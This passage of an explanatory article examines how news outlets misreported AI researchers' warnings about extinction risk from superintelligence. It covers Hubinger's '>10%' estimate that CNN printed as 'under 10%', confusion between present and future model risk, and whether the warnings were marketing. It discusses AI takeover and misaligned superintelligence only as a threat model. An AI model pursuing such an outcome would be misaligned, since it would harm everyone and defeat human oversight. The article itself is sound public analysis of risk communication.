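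Axios argued that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, because they have seen models the public has not. That is a good argument for listening to them about what the newest models can do. It is a weaker argument for listening to them about the odds of extinction, which also depend on future models, governments and rival companies. A lab researcher may know little more about these factors than anyone else.

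### How "over 10%" became "under 10%"

Hubinger put the chance at ">10%". *Gambling with our lives*, CNN's report on his post by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, gave it as "under 10%". Several news sites republished the story with the mistake, including KSL, whose copy linked to Hubinger's post with the right figure. A later version by Gold and colleagues, updated with a statement from Anthropic, still had "under 10%". None of these three copies carries a correction notice, though CNN may have corrected the story elsewhere.

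Someone probably misread the symbol, which other journalists spelled out as "greater than". The mistake reversed Hubinger's estimate. A reader of CNN's version could reasonably have guessed that he meant 1% or 5%, while his actual statement was consistent with 11% or 50%. The mistake also made him sound calmer in an otherwise alarming story, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to frighten anyone.

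CNN also reported that Anthropic had no plan to avoid superintelligence, but Hubinger had said that there was no plan for *aligning* superintelligence. A company that failed to avoid superintelligence but knew how to align it would not have the problem he described.

In an interview carried by the public television station TPT, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar made a different mistake, summarising Hubinger's message as "we think" there is a more than 10 percent chance. Hubinger had given the number only as his own, perhaps so that his employer and colleagues would not have to defend it.

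Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former Anthropic researcher, apparently confusing him with Coxon. The difference affects how readers should judge him, because a current employee has a job, and perhaps shares, to lose. Axios summarised all three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which matches Coxon's warning but shortens Hubinger's timeframe by more than half. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The figure other outlets gave was for views, and one person can view a post many times.

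Critics could be as inaccurate as reporters. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* said that the company's representatives had declared no interest in stopping, though Marks had written in the same post that many staff desperately wanted to slow down. Newport, a computer scientist, presented an admission of helplessness as a threat. He could fairly have objected that they were not slowing down.

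These details mattered because politicians were reading the coverage. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer, wrote a letter on Wednesday of that week calling for a new multinational treaty on AI and citing Hubinger's comments. An official who looked up those comments in CNN's version would have been misled about whether the figure was above or below 10%.

### Low risk now, high risk later

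Hubinger soon wrote in a follow-up post, quoted by Gaydio, that "the risk from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence that might arise when AI builds a smarter version of itself, and thought this was happening faster than expected. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to this post.

He did not withdraw the estimate in the follow-up, and the two statements are consistent, although readers could easily take the follow-up for a retreat. He could, for example, put the chance that existing models will kill everyone at 0.1%, the chance that someone will build a self-improving AI within ten years at 50%, and the chance that such an AI would kill everyone at 20%. The future risk would then be 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, while the risk from present models would still be low.

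People who saw only the first post might have thought that the chatbot on their phone had a one in ten chance of killing them, while those who saw only the follow-up might have thought there was no longer cause for alarm. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) avoided both errors by putting the two statements in one sentence, which shows that a general-interest outlet could report both briefly.

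Anthropic's August risk report should be read with the same care. According to a BBC report republished by Nairobi Law Monthly, the company rated the risk from automated AI research as low but wrote, "We are seeing early signs of potential acceleration." If progress is speeding up, a low rating for today's models is weak evidence about next year's. "Present models" could also mean either the models on sale or all models, including those that only staff can use. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, days before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, it had begun training a significantly more powerful model. Officials who hear that present models are safe should ask which models the speaker means and how soon the next ones will replace them.

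### Whether the warnings are marketing

PinkNews reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC she was shocked by the posts and suspected some of the messaging was "PR and marketing". Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and other critics renewed the suspicion that the companies were inviting regulation to keep out competitors.

There is fairly strong evidence that the individual researchers were sincere. Coxon gave up shares that a successful publicity campaign would have made more valuable. Hubinger openly said that his employer had no plan for the central problem in his own field, which is bad publicity for a company that markets itself as the safe choice. Hall, a journalist for Scientific American, thought no public relations team would have approved the post. If the aim was to attract investors, the immediate results were bad. Wendy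 Hall, the UN adviser, said she would "plead with investors not to invest" in a company with such values, and Newport endorsed Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of both firms' consumer products.

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke adds a historical argument that the researchers are sincere. Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity by 2008, long before any company had a chatbot to sell. People who held this belief when it brought them neither money nor respect did not invent it for a share sale. Hubinger was writing about misaligned AI in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Goedecke makes this argument even though he finds the idea of AI killing everyone too silly to believe. Newport, who is much more hostile, also thought the researchers were sincere and guessed that a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence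 was driving them.

But sincere people can still be useful to a company's marketing. A lab could hire researchers who are honestly afraid and let them talk when their fear makes its products sound impressive. How long they have held the belief is no evidence against this. We have to judge it by what the company does, and Anthropic's response to Coxon looked more like ordinary damage control than marketing. It directed CNN to the milder post, and a spokesperson said that it built models "with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It also said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models.

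Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have long sent one message in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, Axios reported. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI answered its critics by pointing to safeguards it was developing that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious AI incidents. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, conceded that the company did not have that policy yet. If Bores is right about the lobbying, it is good evidence against taking OpenAI's public calls for restraint at face value, but it is hardly evidence about whether Pachocki, who works there, was afraid when he wrote his essay.
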